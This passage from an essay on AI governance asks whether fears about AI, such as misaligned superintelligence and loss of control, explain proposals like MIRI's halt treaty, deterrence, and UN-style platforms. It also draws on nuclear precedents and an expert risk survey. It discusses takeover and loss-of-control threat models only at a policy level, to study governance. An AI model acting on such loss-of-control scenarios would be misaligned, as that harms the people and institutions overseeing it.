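*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published by the World Internet Conference in Beijing, is the clearest example of this. Its appendix lists 25 problems and a mechanism for each, from teaching the public about AI to an emergency procedure by which states could suspend hazardous research and freeze funds. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate the work, and conventions could gradually give it binding force. The mechanisms aren't ranked, so an official who could set up only three would still have to decide which risks mattered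 most. Leaving the order open may have helped a large and varied group agree on the text.

### What MIRI believes besides misalignment

Researchers at MIRI have stated their assumptions more openly than most. In an appendix to their May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher list twelve points on which readers may disagree, and say their plans would change if they were substantially wrong. About half concern the technology. For example, they expect AI to go from roughly human ability to superhuman ability in less than a decade, and they think a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whichever country built it.

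The other points are about governments and which plans are realistic. Barnett and Scher assume that the American government will come to treat AI as a major security issue, and that China will respond to an American project. They think the United States might use advanced AI to seek dominance that nobody could challenge, and that China might threaten war to prevent it. They also assume that states can agree on a long halt and enforce it. Someone could share all their fears about misalignment and still reject any of these assumptions.

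In November 2025, Scher and colleagues answered likely objections to their draft treaty one by one, and their answers show where they disagree with other plans. The table below draws on both papers. Its second column is an inference about what someone who rejected each belief might want instead.

| MIRI's belief | What someone who rejected it might prefer |
|---|---|
| Alignment may take decades | A shared research programme or a short pause |
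| Nobody can reliably predict when training will produce dangerous abilities | A pause that starts when tests find a warning sign |
| Early AI systems can't be relied on to solve alignment | A short pause while AI does the research |
| Defences will often fall behind attacks | Resilience |
| Nobody wins a race to superintelligence | A national project |
| Leaders would act if they understood the danger | National laws, or deterrence |
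| States can detect and stop violations | Deterrence |

Some parts of the treaty follow directly from the fear of misalignment. Scher and colleagues want states to track down chips that companies have already sold, even though new production will soon make those a small share of the total. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If a million of the world's 20 million advanced chips are missing, their share will fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent once there are 100 million, but they can still train as large a model. Missing chips, like hidden data centres, matter more to someone who fears a single dangerous system than to a government worried about losing a race.

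The length of the halt that Scher and colleagues propose reflects their uncertainty as well as their fear. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades, which leaders could end early if the problem proved easier than expected. They also want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, which would remain even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

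Other parts of the treaty are political compromises. Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would be safer on MIRI's own assumptions, because a state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas a state that still had its chips might need very little time. Scher and colleagues nonetheless let states keep their chips, partly to preserve the use of today's AI and partly because they think the plan must be politically viable. They give the United States and China the first seats on the executive council because those countries have the most power over AI, whatever either government believes about alignment.

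The least certain assumption is that leaders who understood the danger would act. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The incidents of summer 2026 gave leaders a reason to reconsider, but Finland and Norway did not ask for a halt in the call they made afterward, and neither the United States nor China supported that call.

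### The same fear, but deterrence instead of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues are almost as worried about superintelligence as MIRI is. They believe that if AI systems carry out AI research at full speed without human involvement, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They want a standard for AI similar to the one the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first nuclear test, when he would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. The two groups also agree that defences against biological weapons can't be relied on, and both reject an American project to dominate the world through AI.

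Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Scher and colleagues about what states will do. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that are meant to trigger a moratorium, such as hacking. They add that without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Scher and colleagues think that governments would accept inspections if they were frightened enough, and that inspectors could do the job if states began soon.

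Advisers who agree about how dangerous each outcome is can still favour different policies if they disagree about whether a halt would hold. Suppose two advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent under deterrence, 5 per cent under a halt treaty that holds, and 45 per cent if states try the treaty and it collapses. If the treaty has probability *p* of holding, trying it gives a risk of 45 − 40*p* per cent, which is lower than 25 when *p* is above 1/2. An adviser who puts *p* at 0.7 expects a risk of 17 per cent from trying the treaty and favours it, while one who puts *p* at 0.3 expects 33 per cent and favours deterrence.

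If both advisers became half as worried, every risk in the example would halve, but the halt would still be the better choice only if it had more than a 50 per cent chance of holding. Their level of worry affects the choice only if the halt has other drawbacks. If those drawbacks are as bad as an extra five percentage points of risk, the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent on the original figures and 75 per cent on the halved ones. Fear of misalignment then matters, but beliefs about whether states will keep their promises still matter a great deal.

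The groups may also differ about what kind of problem alignment is. Scher and colleagues treat it as a hard technical problem that researchers might eventually solve, at which point a halt could end. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling rapid AI progress to steering a large institution that can drift from its purpose. On that view, people have to keep managing the problem and may never reach a point where it is solved and a halt can safely end.

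The two plans are closer than their labels suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize a voluntary moratorium without verification, whereas MIRI's treaty has inspectors and, as a last resort, allows members to disrupt a forbidden project. Hendrycks and colleagues also want enough transparency for rivals to see which data centres are threatening. Barnett and Scher ask what might help states move from mutual threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. A government could start with deterrence because it distrusts its rival, and later accept a treaty without changing its views on AI.

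### The same plan for different reasons

Support for a halt also doesn't reveal what a person fears. Scher and colleagues point out that people who don't worry about misalignment may support a halt to prevent mass unemployment, misuse or conflict between states. Barnett and Scher similarly think their "off switch" would help against terrorism even if their concerns about alignment were mistaken.

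In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The second condition has little to do with alignment. A trade unionist who expected AI to take her members' jobs could sincerely sign the statement, and might still oppose superintelligence after researchers had proved it safe.

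This kind of agreement helps pass a measure, but it can break down when governments decide how to end the measure. If researchers solved alignment after ten years, some supporters of the halt would want to lift it, while others would want to keep it until governments had dealt with unemployment. Before the halt began, the treaty's designers would need to settle which fears would justify keeping it, or leave the decision to an executive council whose members might disagree.

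### Borrowed precedents

People may also choose an institution because they already know it. Officials who learn about dangerous technology from the history of nuclear weapons may ask for a body like the IAEA, whatever they fear from AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA often comes up in them as a model, especially in proposals about standards, monitoring and verification.

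Hatz's review gives only limited support to the idea that precedents determine designs. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits, noting that software is harder to inspect than uranium and that governments don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz finds that researchers often use the nuclear comparison to work out what would fail, or to make a radical idea respectable enough to discuss. Because she included only works that draw on nuclear history, her review can't show how often people choose that precedent over others.

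Nuclear history has also inspired plans that contradict each other. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, and O'Keefe adapted Atoms for Peace. Emery-Xu and colleagues started from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposed an "NPT+" that would let some advanced AI spread under agreed norms and would share its benefits. They also revived a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Because the same history has led to proposals for deterrence, a suppliers' club and an international monopoly, it can't by itself explain why somebody chose one of them.

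Beliefs about risk seem to influence which precedents people choose. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* borrows from nuclear safety, climate, trade, health and transport. To address unequal development, it uses the principle in climate treaties that richer countries should carry more of the burden, and the special treatment of poorer countries in trade law. Someone worried mainly about terrorism would have little reason to use those two precedents.

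History can still affect a design by changing what people think is possible. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others getting the bomb. A reader who accepts this account may doubt that China would join a treaty while it was behind in AI, however much it and the United States feared superintelligence.

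### Interests of companies and states

A sceptic could explain a proposal by who gains from it rather than by the fears it states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* criticises export controls, "technological blockades" and rules made by small groups of countries. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, ZTE and China's main state telecoms companies, and the United States restricts chip sales to China. The paper also presents Chinese rules on labelling AI-made content as an example for others. But one of its two leaders works at Cambridge, and its concern about access has a factual basis. According to figures it cites, 75 per cent of the most powerful supercomputers are in the Global North and less than 1 per cent are in Africa.

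American proposals deserve the same scrutiny. Hendrycks's two co-authors were Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Scale AI prepared training data for AI developers and worked for the US military. Their strategy would have states buy more AI-enabled weapons and make more chips and drones at home. But it also invites China to sabotage any American project that threatens to dominate, which hardly benefits the technology industry.

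Self-interest explains the companies' dispute over a common standards body better than beliefs about risk do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which founded the body, lead the market. Meta, which competes with them, and Nvidia, which sells chips across the industry, oppose it. This doesn't show that anyone is insincere, since people who run leading laboratories may also see the most alarming test results.

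Interests and beliefs are hard to separate because interests can shape beliefs. The World Internet Conference's contributors argue that a country's level of development affects which risks it notices. Rich countries with AI industries concentrate on security and staying ahead, and poorer ones on getting access. If that is right, a minister from a country without data centres may sincerely think exclusion is the main danger, and her country's position may still be the reason.

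Cases where fear and interest conflict are the most informative. MIRI spent years on technical alignment research before shifting to policy in 2023 and 2024. Its staff now propose strict limits on AI research, including some that safety researchers might find inconvenient. An institute that cared mostly about its budget could have asked governments to fund more alignment research instead. This is some evidence that the staff are sincere, though an organisation that campaigns about extinction also has reasons to keep the subject prominent.

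### The audience, and what a proposal is for

Barnett and Scher wrote their agenda partly for the US national security community. They emphasised the ability to stop AI development, which they think should be uncontroversial, and explained how it would help against terrorism and instability. Six months later they helped write the draft treaty, which describes a halt in full. Their main fear and preferred outcome had not changed, but in the agenda they had asked readers to prepare for a halt, so someone who read only that could have mistaken MIRI's position for a more moderate one.

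A document's purpose can affect how much power its institutions have. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as an end goal and don't expect governments to adopt it soon. A UN resolution has to win votes within months, so its sponsors remove anything that would lose votes. Differences between the two reflect whether the text was negotiated as much as they reflect beliefs about risk. The first stages of MIRI's plan would be fairer to compare with what diplomats have agreed.

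Hendrycks and colleagues also chose their readers carefully. They present AI as a matter of national security and want the West to stay at the forefront. Defence officials are used to deterrence, so a plan based on it may persuade them where a call for global cooperation would not. The text alone doesn't show whether Hendrycks and colleagues chose deterrence because they thought it would work or partly because their readers would take it seriously.

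### When the remedy comes first

People may sometimes start with an institution they like and then describe the danger to fit it. Hendrycks and colleagues look at AI through a "national security lens" and identify three threats: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape control. They don't list discrimination in welfare offices, which the deterrence they propose would do nothing about. The World Internet Conference's contributors want a central UN platform and, as one would expect, treat the fragmentation of AI governance as a major problem.

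These examples fit both explanations, since someone who sincerely believed fragmentation was dangerous would also want a central platform. The order of events can help distinguish the two, and MIRI's history suggests that the fear came first there. Its researchers already worried about misalignment when they were trying to solve it themselves, and they still worried about it when they later turned to international restrictions.

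In the less central parts of their argument, Scher and colleagues may have chosen the proposal first and the risks afterwards. They list other problems that a halt would reduce, including unemployment and wars between states. A halt probably would reduce some of these, but someone who started from a concern about unemployment would be unlikely to design a treaty around the number of operations in a training run. To find a proposal's main purpose, readers can ask which risk explains its details, such as the thresholds and the powers of inspectors.

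### What 272 experts said

Proposals come from the few people who feel strongly enough to write them, but a survey can reach a wider group. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

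For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a future in which companies and governments carried on as usual, and once for a future in which they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these, with the closest threat models added:

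| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Closest threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Misuse or misalignment |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Race |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Misuse |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | Present harms, in part |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Present harms |

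The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With precautions, five risks remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. The estimates may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Almost four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, so the estimates are a poor guide to what experts elsewhere fear.

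These results don't favour any one set of institutions. The top five risks cover all four threat models, and their average ratings differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues defined the first risk, dangerous capabilities, to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and simple failures, so an expert who gave it the maximum rating might want controls on chip sales or a laboratory for alignment research.

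The panel's high severity ratings don't show how many risks each expert feared, because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, with between 34 and 163 people rating each one. A specialist in fraud and a specialist in bioweapons could each have been alarmed about one risk and given no opinion on the other's. The typical expert may therefore fear only a few risks, in which case a single fear could still help predict which institution that expert prefers.

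Another question came closer to individual priorities by having each expert choose the three risks that concerned them most. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5 per cent of lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, on 26.8 per cent of lists, followed by centralised power on 23.5 per cent. Almost three quarters of the experts therefore left even the most popular choice off their lists. If people's proposals follow their concerns, this is enough disagreement to produce very different proposals.

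The survey can't show whether proposals follow beliefs about risk, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about international functions or which measures would work. They asked who was responsible for dealing with each risk, and for nearly every risk the experts gave high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a category that included governments, regulators and standards bodies. Beliefs about risk may have little effect on who people think should act. The category may also be too broad to show differences, since someone who wanted a global inspectorate and someone who wanted a national privacy regulator would both have chosen it.

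### How to test the link

Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people about their fears and their preferred institutions. They could recruit officials, engineers and campaigners from many countries and ask how likely each kind of harm was, how long alignment might take and whether rival states would keep an agreement. Each person would then divide 100 points among the eight functions listed by Ho and colleagues. If threat models mattered most, people's fears would predict how they divided their points much better than their nationality, employer or trust in other states would.

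Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether people's beliefs about risk came before their proposals or after them. To test this, the researchers could ask half the participants about institutions before asking them about risk. If people who had just argued for supplier controls then rated misuse as more dangerous than others did, their proposals would be influencing their beliefs about risk.

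The study could also vary the facts that participants are given. Some would read that researchers had solved alignment but that terrorists could easily misuse AI, and others would read the opposite. Half of each group would also read that inspectors could reliably detect secret training runs, and the other half that they could not. If the second change moved more points than the first, beliefs about feasibility would matter more than the threat model. The study would need about 500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point shift in one function, assuming that individual answers typically varied by 20 points around the average. People may answer differently about imaginary facts than about real ones, so it would help to ask them again after a major incident or a breakthrough in verification.

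An easier test would use existing documents. Researchers could take the 49 proposals that Maas and Villalobos sorted into seven models, remove everything about institutions, and ask readers to guess each proposal's model from its description of the risks. Random guesses would get about seven right, and always choosing the most common model would do somewhat better. If readers got 35 right, they could clearly infer a lot about the proposed institution from the description of the risks. The researchers could then give other readers only the authors' employers and countries, and see whether they did just as well.
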